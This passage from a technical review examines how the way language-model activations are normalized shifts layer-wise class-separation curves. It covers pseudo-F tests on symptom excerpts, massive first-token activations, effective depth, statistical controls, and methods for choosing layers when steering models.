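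Pseudo-$F$ is about 1 when the groups don't differ. The P-value comes from shuffling the group labels 9,999 times and counting how often the shuffled data score at least as high as the real data. For the Euclidean distance between averages, pseudo-$F$ is the trace Fisher ratio $J$ multiplied by a constant, which is 24 for 51 examples in three groups.

Pseudo-$F$ also responds to unequal spread. If all three groups have the same centre, pseudo-$F$ averages about 1.6 when the 8 suicidality excerpts have four times the variance of the others, and about 0.7 when the 24 bodily excerpts do instead. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran a second test, PERMDISP, which compares how far each group's examples lie from that group's centre. They looked for the highest pseudo-$F$ only among layers where spread did not differ significantly on this test (P above 0.05).

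| Distance | Activations | Peak layer | Pseudo-$F$ | P-value for unequal spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, between averages | raw | 21 | 6.91 | 0.43 |
| Euclidean, between averages | unit length | 35 | 3.66 | 0.11 |
| Earth Mover's | raw | 21 | 2.83 | 0.47 |
| Earth Mover's | unit length | 35 | 2.47 | 0.19 |
| Energy | raw | 21 | 6.49 | 0.65 |
| Energy | unit length | 35 | 5.77 | 0.06 |
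| Cosine, between averages | raw | 36 | 6.35 | 0.07 |
| Cosine, between averages | unit length | 40 | 6.37 | 0.08 |

The move from 21 to 35 must come from differences in activation norm among tokens within the same layer. The growth of norms with depth can't explain it, because a common scale factor cancels in pseudo-$F$. The first token's huge norm can't explain it either, because Zhu and colleagues left that token out at every layer.

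Cosine ignores the length of the averages, so scaling the averages could not have changed it. The two cosine rows differ, so the scaling must have come before the averaging. Scaling at that stage gives every token the same weight in its excerpt's average, but this had little effect, moving the cosine peak by four layers and hardly changing its height. The raw Euclidean and raw cosine curves use the same averages, yet their peaks are 15 layers apart. They differ mainly in whether they take the length of each average into account, so length probably accounts for most of the shift.

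Small differences in length can matter this much because the three group means are almost parallel. Zhu and colleagues report a condition number of about 14,600 for the matrix of inner products between the means at layer 21. If the means are equally long and equally far apart, this implies that the distance between any two of them is only about 2% of their length. An excerpt whose average is 2% longer than usual is then shifted by about the distance between two groups.

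Activation length probably helps to separate the groups at layer 21. The Euclidean pseudo-$F$ reaches 6.91 there on raw activations, but on unit-length activations it never exceeds 3.66 at any eligible layer. If layer 21 passes the spread check in both versions, normalization cuts its score by nearly half. If length had varied independently of the symptoms, removing it should have reduced the spread within the groups and raised the score.

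A difference in norm between the mood and bodily descriptions needn't reflect the symptoms themselves. Some of the mood descriptions have more than 100 words, while many of the bodily ones have about 15. An average over few tokens tends to have a larger norm, because less of the variation between tokens cancels out. The wording also differs, since 11 of the 24 bodily descriptions in the published texts begin with "The person" and none of the 19 mood descriptions do. Differences like these could affect either version of the curve.

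### Is layer 21 the better choice?

Zhu and colleagues chose layer 21 for their later experiments partly because three raw distances agree on it, but the three normalized versions agree just as well on layer 35. In both cases, the distances are computed from the same activations, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

Another reason was that 6.91 is the highest eligible value in the whole comparison. However, pseudo-$F$ values from different distances aren't comparable. Let $A$ be the mean squared distance between excerpts of the same group and $B$ the mean for excerpts of different groups. If these are the same for all groups, the group sizes here give

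$$\text{pseudo-}F \approx 1 + 15.7\left(\frac{B}{A} - 1\right).$$

A pseudo-$F$ of 3.66 for the normalized Euclidean distance therefore means that $B$ is about 17% larger than $A$. The cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance between the averages after scaling them to unit length, so switching to it roughly squares the ratio $B/A$, from 1.17 to 1.37. This raises pseudo-$F$ from 3.66 to about 6.8, even if the activations are no better separated. It may be the main reason that the cosine curves' values, 6.35 and 6.37, are higher than 3.66.

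Their best argument is the spread check. Its P-values are 0.43 to 0.65 at layer 21 for the raw distances, and 0.06 to 0.19 at the later peaks. But a P-value above 0.05 doesn't show that the spreads are equal, particularly when one group has only 8 examples. The check also affects where the peaks appear, because the layers it excludes can have a higher pseudo-$F$ than the reported peak. Part of the shift from layer 21 to layer 35 could come from a change in which layers pass the check.

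The later experiments use only layer 21. On 846 new texts, a direction computed there scored a randomly chosen depressive text higher than a randomly chosen happy one 79% of the time. Without the same figure for layer 35, we can't tell which preparation led to the better layer.

The comparison covers one model and a small set of texts, and has no margin of error for the peak layers. It is still a good reason not to report a best layer from only one way of preparing the activations. The broader shape is more stable, since all eight peaks lie between 34% and 65% of the model's depth.

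### How one token can bend a curve

Zhu and colleagues avoided a larger distortion by discarding the first token. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that massive activations appear abruptly at a single layer in models of different sizes and families, such as layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. Before layer 7, the first token's vector is about as long as the others. At layer 7, the normalization before the MLP amplifies the first token's vector far more than the others, because much of its size lies in coordinates with large gains. The MLP then makes it several hundred times larger. The residual stream carries the result through the middle layers with little change in length or direction, and the direction is nearly the same for every input.

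If a study averages over tokens, a vector that is the same in every text may not cancel when one compares class means, because its contribution to each text's average depends on how many tokens the text has. Let the first token's vector be $300u$, where $u$ is a unit vector, and let the other tokens' vectors have norms of about 1. In a text with $T$ tokens, the first token adds $(300/T)\,u$ to the average. Suppose that without this contribution, the class means are 0.15 apart at right angles to $u$ and the spread within the classes is 0.3, so the scaled centroid distance is $S = 0.5$.

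If the texts in both classes have about 50 tokens, with a standard deviation of 10, the contribution has a mean of about 6 and a standard deviation of about 1.2. This adds to the spread:

$$S \approx \frac{0.15}{\sqrt{0.3^2 + 1.2^2}} \approx 0.12 .$$

The separation score would fall from 0.5 to 0.12 at the layer where the massive activation appears, stay low through the middle layers, and recover if a later layer cancels the activation, even though the categories are equally distinct throughout.

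If instead every text in class A has 50 tokens and every text in class B has 60, the contributions are 6 and 5. They now differ by class:

$$S = \frac{\sqrt{0.15^2 + 1^2}}{0.3} \approx 3.4 .$$

The same massive activation now produces a broad peak in the middle layers, only because the classes differ in text length. $S$ is a ratio score, but dividing by the spread doesn't prevent either distortion. Normalizing each token before averaging prevents both, because the first token then contributes only $1/T$ to the average. Leaving out the first token or using only the last token also prevents them.

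Massive activations also affect measures of how compressed a layer is. These measures estimate how many directions the token vectors of one text occupy. In many models this number drops in the middle layers, which researchers call a compression valley. Gahtan et al. and Shi et al. both cite Queipo-de Llano et al. (2026), who attribute these valleys to massive activations.

The arithmetic makes this plausible. If one token in 100 has norm 300 and the others have norm 1, that token supplies

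$$\frac{300^2}{300^2 + 99} \approx 99.9\%$$

of the total squared length. The text then appears to occupy a single direction, even though the other 99 vectors may be as varied as before. A compression valley in the middle layers is therefore weak evidence that the model has discarded information there, and it doesn't measure the separation between categories at all.

### Effective depth with and without token normalization

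Gahtan and colleagues tested how much such tokens affect a different summary, which they call effective depth. It measures how similar a model's layers are to one another. For each pair of layers, they compute linear CKA, a similarity score between 0 and 1 that ignores rotation and common scaling. Let $\hat\varrho(k)$ be the average score for layers that are $k$ steps apart. In a model with $L$ layers, effective depth is

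$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L}{1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\left(1 - \tfrac{k}{L}\right)\hat\varrho(k)} .$$

$D_{\text{eff}}$ equals 1 if all layers are alike and $L$ if no two layers have anything in common. Adding outputs to a residual stream is enough to keep it low. If all layers add unrelated outputs of the same size, the similarity between layers $i$ and $j$ (with $i<j$) is $i/j$, and $D_{\text{eff}}$ is $2L/(L+1)$, which is always below 2. Gahtan and colleagues use this value as a reference and report how far below it each model falls.

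They ran 10,000 web passages through 16 models and averaged the activations over each passage, first as they were and then with every token normalized before averaging. Five of the models show the range of results:

| Model | Largest first-token norm, relative to other tokens | Gap below the reference, raw | Gap, tokens normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.5 | 41.2% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.9 | 44.4% | 44.6% |
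| Mistral-7B | 203 | 21.1% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 310 | 23.9% | 41.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 11 | −17.0% | 34.4% |

Normalization has little effect in the two models with an ordinary first token. It roughly doubles the gap in Mistral and Llama. In Gemma-3-12B it reverses the gap's sign. Gemma's layers seemed unusually varied before normalization, but afterward the model resembles the others. The size of the first-token spike doesn't predict the size of the change, since Gemma's spike is much smaller than Llama's.

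Two other controls also made Gemma-3-12B's gap positive. Removing the direction in which the passages vary most at each layer gives 31.4%. For using only the second token of each passage, Gahtan and colleagues report 41.6% in one table and 35.3% in another. This second control excludes the first token, but it also does not average over the rest of the passage, so it is harder to interpret than token normalization.

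For Gemma-3-27B, the size that Zhu and colleagues studied, the gap is −8.3% on raw activations and 7.4% after token normalization. Removing the three directions of greatest variance raises it to 28.0%. Token normalization therefore doesn't remove everything that sets this model apart, and a few directions still have a large influence on the gap.

Gahtan and colleagues also measured models with random weights. The ratio $D_{\text{eff}}/L$ differed by at most 0.018 between a trained model and its random counterpart. They take this as a sign that the architecture largely determines the ratio's order of magnitude. The differences are small partly because effective depth is divided by $L$. For Qwen3.5-2B, the ratio is 0.045 after training and 0.063 with random weights, so training lowers effective depth by almost 30%. For Llama-3.1-8B, training raises effective depth by about the same proportion.

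A model with random weights is a poor guide to the effects of massive activations, because these develop during training. In an untrained Gemma-3-4B, the first token's norm is no larger than the other tokens' norms, and the gap is 43.7% with or without token normalization. In the trained model, the gap is 2.2% on raw activations and 30.8% on normalized ones.

These experiments show that normalizing the tokens can change the result of a measure even when that measure ignores common scaling. They concern the similarity between layers, so they don't show that any particular class separation curve is wrong.

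### Rises towards the last layer

The rising distance curve in *CLUE* is the clearest example of a trend that growing activation norms could produce, because it measures raw centroid distance. It is an open question whether a ratio score would also rise.

Cosines don't depend on activation norms, yet some of them also rise in late layers. In *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B prompts containing a few labelled examples and a new text to classify by sentiment, news topic or question type. The accuracy of a logistic regression probe peaks in the early-to-middle layers, while the cosine between the hidden state and the correct answer's unembedding vector sharpens only in the final layers.

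Normalizing each hidden state would leave the cosine curve unchanged, so longer vectors can't explain its late rise. The last point could be an exception if it already includes the model's final normalization, whose gains also change a vector's direction.

The probe curve is less certain. If the probe had a fixed penalty, the penalty would have had less effect on the longer activations in later layers, and this alone could have lowered the accuracy there.

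Choraria and colleagues also multiplied the hidden states at each layer by the unembedding matrix and converted the resulting scores into probabilities, to estimate the effective number of words sharing the probability. In the later layers, this number falls to about the number of possible labels. If they didn't normalize the hidden states first, growth in their norm would lower this number. For example, if one of 1,000 words scores 1 point higher than the rest, the effective number of words, calculated as $1/\sum_w p_w^2$, is 997. If the hidden state becomes 8.3 times as long, the lead grows to 8.3 points and the effective number falls to 1.6, although the ranking is the same.

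Prompts without the labelled examples are a useful control, because their probabilities stay spread over many words at the same layers. General growth in activation norms with depth would affect prompts with and without the examples, so it can't fully explain the difference unless the examples also give the hidden states much larger norms.

### Peaks in the middle

Zhang and Rayz compared instructions to make programming tasks harder or easier, and instructions to raise or lower the tasks' level on Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of how much thinking a task requires. In the general-purpose model, their variance ratio peaked at layer 29 of 48 for difficulty and layer 28 for Bloom level. In the version specialized for code, it peaked at layer 28 for difficulty and layer 36 for Bloom level.

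The peak ratio for harder against easier tasks is about 0.030 in the general model and 0.011 in the code model. Both values are small but well above the 0.0004 or so that sampling error alone would give with 2,520 tasks in each class. The peaks are unlikely to come from massive activations at the first token, because Zhang and Rayz used the last token of the instruction.

In the general model, both contrasts peak at almost the same layer, which suggests that the model encodes them in related regions. The peaks could also coincide because of the denominator, within-class variance. Both contrasts use the same tasks and prompt template, so this variance probably changes similarly across layers for each. If it is unusually low around layer 28, both ratios will tend to peak there. Plotting the numerator and denominator separately would help distinguish the two explanations. In the code model,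 the peaks are eight layers apart, so the denominator can't fully explain where they fall.

The trace Fisher ratio and the classification accuracy in *Emotion2Skill* both peak at layer 24 of 36. The classifier compares cosines, so differences in length between the activations being classified can't have created the accuracy peak. The emotion directions come from averages that start at the 50th token of each story, which excludes the first token. Both choices make the peak's approximate position fairly credible, though *Emotion2Skill* doesn't report either curve for standardized or whitened activations.

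How accuracy changes beyond the peak is much less clear, because the study tested only every second layer from 16 to 28. Accuracy drops from 37.2% at layer 24 to 33.6% at layer 26, then recovers to 35.1% at layer 28. The untested layers could show a decline, a plateau or a higher peak. In the 40-layer Qwen3-14B, the best of the seven layers tested was layer 26, at a similar relative depth.

The GPT-2 structural probes of Vigneaux and colleagues give the best example of a peak that token normalization leaves almost unmoved.

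### Declines in the last layers

Standardizing each dimension removes most of the late decline that Timkey and van Schijndel examined, which is the clearest example of a trend that depends on the normalization. But not every late decline is an artifact. In Llama-2, the early peak for word senses remained after Liu and colleagues corrected the cosines.

The table below lists the main trends. A trend survives a preparation if its direction or approximate peak stays the same. "Untested" means the study doesn't report a comparison that would show whether the trend survives.

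| Trend | Source | Token normalization | Per-layer standardization | Whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw centroid distance rises to the last layers | *CLUE* | untested | untested | untested |
| Cosine with the correct answer rises late | Choraria and colleagues | survives, because cosines ignore length | untested | untested |
| Next-token prediction error falls steadily | He and Su | survives, and is noisier without it | survives | survives, because least squares can undo it |
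| Symptom groups separate best at layer 21 | Zhu and colleagues | disappears (peak moves to layer 35) | untested | untested |
| Symptom groups separate best somewhere in the middle | Zhu and colleagues | survives | untested | untested |
| Grammar probe peaks in the middle | Vigneaux and colleagues | survives | untested | untested |
| Difficulty instructions separate best at layers 28–36 of 48 | Zhang and Rayz | untested | untested | untested |
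| Emotions separate best at layer 24 of 36 | *Emotion2Skill* | untested | untested | untested |
| Concepts have several peaks | Henry | untested | untested | untested |
| Probe accuracy peaks in early-to-middle layers | Choraria and colleagues | untested | untested | untested |
| Agreement with human similarity ratings declines late | Timkey and van Schijndel | untested | disappears | untested |

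## How to test whether a layer curve reflects the categories or the scale

The four ways of preparing activations give different curves partly because they suit different questions. A linear classifier can use a direction that the next sublayer doesn't use, and a layer where the classes are easy to tell apart may be a poor place to intervene. It helps to decide on the question before choosing a preparation and a score to fit it.

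| Question | Preparation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Could a linear classifier recover the category? | per-layer standardization, using the training examples' statistics | held-out accuracy of a probe, with the penalty tuned at each layer |
| How distinct are the categories in what the next sublayer receives? | token normalization without the gain | scaled centroid distance $S$, or the same probe |
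| How large is the class difference compared with all other variation? | raw activations | $S$ |
| Where does an intervention change the output? | raw activations, to build the steering vector | change in the model's answers on held-out prompts |

The cross-validated Mahalanobis distance is an alternative for the first question if there are several times as many examples as dimensions. It can keep rising after a probe's accuracy has reached 100%. Raw centroid distance on its own is not the right measure for any of the four questions.

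### Three controls on an invented data set

The data in this example are invented. Four true statements (class A) and four false ones (class B) pass through a model with three layers and two dimensions. At layer 1 their activations are

- class A: (5, 0), (4, 3), (3, −4), (0, 5)
- class B: (5, 0), (4, −3), (3, 4), (0, −5)

The class means are (3, 1) and (3, −1), so the raw centroid distance $D$ is 2. Layer 2 multiplies every activation by 3. At layer 3, all eight activations point in the same direction. Their norms are 38, 39, 41 and 42 in class A, and 58, 59, 61 and 62 in class B.

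| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average norm | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| Raw centroid distance $D$ | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| $D$ after rescaling to average norm 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Scaled centroid distance $S$ | 0.52 | 0.52 | 12.6 |
| Accuracy from the norm alone | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Ways of splitting the examples that give at least this $D$ | 28 of 35 | 28 of 35 | 1 of 35 |

The first control divides every activation by its layer's average norm and recomputes the curve. Here the curve becomes flat, so growth in norm is enough to explain the whole tenfold rise in the raw $D$ curve, which could otherwise be read as the model steadily forming a concept of truth. If a trend survives this control in a real study, a common scale factor can't have caused it. Normalization shouldn't change a ratio score. If it does, some setting is probably in fixed units, such as a constant added to the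 covariance matrix.

The curve can be flat after rescaling even when the activations change between layers. $S$ jumps at layer 3 because the spread within the classes becomes very small compared with the distance between them, and dividing by the average norm doesn't account for that spread.

The second control is to predict the class from the norm alone, by choosing a threshold on some examples and testing it on others. In the invented data, all norms are equal at layers 1 and 2, so no threshold can beat 50%. At layer 3, a threshold of 50 classifies every example correctly. After a result like this, researchers should check whether the classes differ in text length or final token. They should also score activations scaled to unit norm, because the directions may still carry information about the class. In the invented data, this scaling makes all eight activations at layer 3 identical, so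 the classes differ there only in norm.

The third control shuffles the labels and recomputes the score. There are 35 ways to split eight examples into two groups of four. At layer 1, 28 of the 35 splits give a $D$ of at least 2, so the true labels separate the examples no better than chance. At layer 3, only the true split gives a $D$ of at least 20. Using $S$ instead of $D$ gives the same counts, because the total variation at a layer doesn't depend on the labels.

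Real studies have too many possible splits to list, so researchers draw a thousand or more at random. Applying each random split to every layer gives a chance curve, which can itself rise or fall with depth. In the invented data, a random split gives a typical $D$ of about 3 at layer 1 and 9 at layer 2 because the activations are longer at layer 2. To test a peak, researchers should compare it with the highest point of each chance curve, since the best of 48 layers will look good by chance. If the texts come in matched pairs, each random split should swap labels only within pairs.

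### Four more controls

The next control recomputes the curve without the first token, and then without the top one, three and five dimensions by variance. The dimensions must be chosen without using the labels. If the curve hardly changes, outliers aren't responsible for its shape. Otherwise, the removed dimensions either carried the class difference or hid it behind unrelated variation, and scoring them alone shows which.

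Running the same texts through copies of the model with random weights tests whether the rise in the score across layers depends on training. If several random copies show the same rise, the architecture and the wording of the texts are enough to produce it. If only the trained model shows the rise, training matters, but scale could still be the cause, because norms can grow much faster in trained models and massive activations develop only during training.

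Bootstrapping estimates how precisely a peak's layer can be determined from the data. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the examples, with replacement and keeping any matched pairs together, then recomputes the whole curve and records its highest layer. If the peaks from a thousand repetitions cluster at layers 20 to 22, that supports a claim about that region. If half of them fall at layer 21 and half at layer 35, there is no basis for choosing one peak over the other. A typical resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, which raises the score expected by chance, so the method is better for estimating a peak's position than its height. It doesn't measure how far the peak would move with texts from a different source.

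Finally, the means, standard deviations, whitening map and probe penalty should all come from training examples, and the published curve from held-out ones. A large gap between the training and held-out curves means that the method has fitted noise. If the best layer is also reported as a result, choosing it requires a third set of examples. Splitting by topic or template is stricter than splitting at random, because it also tests whether the separation carries over to new wording.

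### Choosing layers for steering

These controls can rule out a bad curve, but several curves may pass them and still differ. Steering, which means adding a vector to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour, might help to choose between them. If the layers with high separation scores are also the best layers to steer, that would seem to support the score.

Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, select layers for steering in this spirit. Their method reuses the activations from which the steering vectors come, so it never has to test a layer by steering there. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, the score of a layer is the sum of two terms, discriminability and consistency:

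$$D_l = \frac{v^\top S_b\,v}{v^\top S_t\,v}, \qquad C_l = \frac1N\sum_i \cos(\delta_i, v).$$

Here $v$ is the steering direction with length 1, $S_b$ and $S_t$ are the between-class and total scatter matrices of the standardized activations, and $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two activations of pair $i$. $D_l$ is the share of the variance along $v$ that lies between the classes. If the classes are of equal size and their means are $u$ within-class standard deviations apart along $v$, then $D_l = u^2/(4+u^2)$. This is 0.8 at $u = 4$ and 0.96 at $u = 10$, so $D_l$ varies little among well-separated layers, and the consistency term largely determines their ranking.

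Nguyen and colleagues argue that separability is the wrong criterion. Their method, TopoSteer, favours layers where the pair differences are widely scattered. It has a standardized variant and a unit-length variant. The unit-length variant also divides each standardized difference by its length, so only the direction counts. Token normalization, by contrast, acts on the activations before subtraction.

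The experiment tested five instruction-tuned models on six persona tasks, in which a model answers Yes or No to questions about a trait such as conscientiousness. Each task used about 700 pairs to compute the steering vectors and layer scores, and 100 held-out examples to measure the result. The result is the average probability the model gives to the answer that matches the trait. The table shows averages over the six tasks when each method steers at three layers at once. The random baseline picks its layers at random from the middle third of the model.

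| Model | No steering | Random layers | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer, standardized | TopoSteer, unit-length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7% | 73.4% | 75.1% | 80.5% | 77.4% |
| Llama-8B | 77.6% | 85.8% | 86.4% | 85.9% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.3% | 61.6% | 66.2% | 61.1% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.2% | 85.2% | 85.0% | 85.9% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7% | 82.9% | 81.8% | 83.7% | 83.6% |

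The most striking case is conscientiousness in Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers numbered from 0. LayerNavigator chose layers 21–23 and scored 51.58%, below the unsteered model's 69.41%. The unit-length variant chose layers 33–35 and scored 84.86%. In half of the training pairs, the answer that expresses the trait is Yes. If the test questions are balanced in the same way, a model that always gave the same answer would score about 50%, so steering at layers 21–23 may have broken the model's ability to answer the questions at all.

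Both methods standardize the activations, so the result doesn't show that the choice of preparation made the difference. The standardized variant of TopoSteer also chose layers 21–23 and reached 51.58%. None of the selection scores changes with a common scale factor, so the experiment can't show whether a raw or a rescaled curve is better.

In 15 comparisons (five models, each with one, two or three steered layers), the unit-length variant beats LayerNavigator 10 times, ties once and loses four times. The standardized variant wins seven times, ties once and loses seven times. On the two larger Qwen models, most differences are below one percentage point. Such small differences mean little, because the published results for identical sets of layers can differ by almost 0.4 points on a single task.

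The success on Qwen2.5-3B may also be explained more simply by the choice of the last layers than by the scatter of the differences. The unit-length variant ranked layer 35 first for all six tasks and chose layers 33–35 for four of them. A fixed rule to steer at the last three layers would have made nearly the same choices, and the random baseline never samples those layers.

Henry reports a case where a control for depth changed the conclusion. In his companion study, directions extracted just past a concept allocation zone were more precise than those from the peak in 341 of 493 concept-model pairs. He had expected this because a concept's direction keeps rotating within the zone and settles afterwards. Against a depth-matched control, the directions from just past the zone were more precise in only 263 of the 493 pairs, which is not a significant advantage. Most of the benefit came from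 using a deeper layer, whether or not the direction had settled there.

The evidence against separability is also disputed. Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Predictable Steering*, report that the discriminability index $d'$, which measures how well the classes separate along the steering direction, reliably identifies the best layer for steering. In its usual form, $d'$ is the $u$ in the formula above, so it would rank layers exactly as $D_l$ does on the same activations. But selecting by $D_l$ alone gave the worst average of any method on Qwen2.5-3B, 56.4% with three layers. The results may differ because of the models, the concepts or the preparation, or because the best single layer and its neighbours needn't be the best set of three.

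### Separation and causal effect

Steering success shows where to intervene, not how separable the classes are. An intervention can fail at a layer with perfectly separable classes because the vector has little effect on later sublayers, or because it pushes the activations too far from those the model normally processes.

Steering can also succeed for reasons unrelated to separability. If the vector is added to the output of the last layer, only the final normalization and the unembedding remain, so it shifts the balance between Yes and No by roughly the same amount for every question. That could correct a general bias towards one answer or change the model's confidence, but it couldn't help the model recognize which answer fits the trait. In Qwen2.5-3B, steering at layer 35 alone raised the conscientiousness figure from 69.41% to 77.87%.

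Henry, again drawing on his companion studies, reports that the causal effect of removing a direction is also displaced from the separation peak. In Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, the class direction persists after the peak, so removing it works about equally well at many later layers. Removal at late layers does the least damage to the model's other abilities, which makes a layer past the peak the best choice. He also found that removal had a negligible effect in some high-scoring shallow zones but reduced separation by about 30% in some lower-scoring deep zones.

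These removal experiments have a circularity problem, which Henry acknowledges. Removing the direction that joins the class means sets $S$ to zero at that layer, whatever the direction does in the model. Only the reduction that remains at the final layer is informative, and even that favours deep removals, because fewer sublayers remain to restore the difference. A pilot study avoided the circularity by measuring next-token predictions. Removing the class direction had a specific effect in 27 of 28 models, but removing it at the peak suppressed the behaviour no more than removing it at a matched control layer. This doesn't support the idea that the peak is especially important to the model's behaviour, though a pilot at single layers can't exclude a small effect.

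The size of the intervention has to be comparable across layers too. Adding a vector of fixed length changes the direction of a long activation less than that of a short one. Nguyen and colleagues add the raw difference between class means, which grows with any common scale factor. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found that prompts for three traits also shift the activations of Llama and Qwen models by a larger absolute distance in later layers. Reporting the length of the added vector relative to the layer's average activation norm makes such experiments easier to compare.

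If the goal is to choose a layer for intervention, it is often practical to test interventions directly. Nguyen and colleagues compared their standardized variant with W2S-Multi, a 2026 method by Nelwan and Wicaksono that steers at every layer on 200 labelled validation prompts per task and learns which layers suit which prompt. W2S-Multi averaged 81.25% and took 15.9 minutes, compared with 78.90% and 8.4 minutes for the standardized variant. The unit-length variant averages 81.5% over the same settings, but it falls behind when Qwen2.5-3B is excluded, at 82.8% compared with 84.4%. None of these figures can replace a held-out probe for measuring how separable the classes are.

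### What to report

A paper should state how it numbers layers, because the same activations can have different numbers under different conventions. Henry's layer 0 is the output of the first transformer block, while Hugging Face's library puts the embeddings at position 0. The paper should also name the exact model and software version, and state whether the last point on the curve includes the final normalization.

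A paper should state which token positions the activations come from, how the first token was handled, and whether the activations were normalized before or after averaging. It should give the full formula for the score, including any added constant, probe penalty or shrinkage, and explain how these were chosen. It should also report the number of examples per class, how the texts were paired, and which texts were used to compute each mean or covariance.

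Next to the main curve, a paper should plot the average norm at each layer and, for any ratio score, the numerator and denominator as separate lines. This takes almost no extra work and shows whether a peak comes from a larger class difference or a smaller spread. The same figure should include the shuffled curves and the bootstrap range of the peak.

Others can recompute $D$, $S$ and their standardized versions from the class means and the within-class variance of each dimension, but they need the individual activations for token normalization and whitening. For 500 examples, 4,096 dimensions and 48 layers, the activations take up about 200 megabytes at 16 bits per number, or twice that at 32 bits, so there is rarely a good reason not to publish them.

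Henry publishes his activations and code, and his correction shows why a written description isn't enough. When he tried to reproduce the first version's claim that concepts peak in a similar order across models, he couldn't fully work out from the published text how he had computed the original figure. The missing details included which version of the peak detector he had used and the minimum height he had set for a peak.
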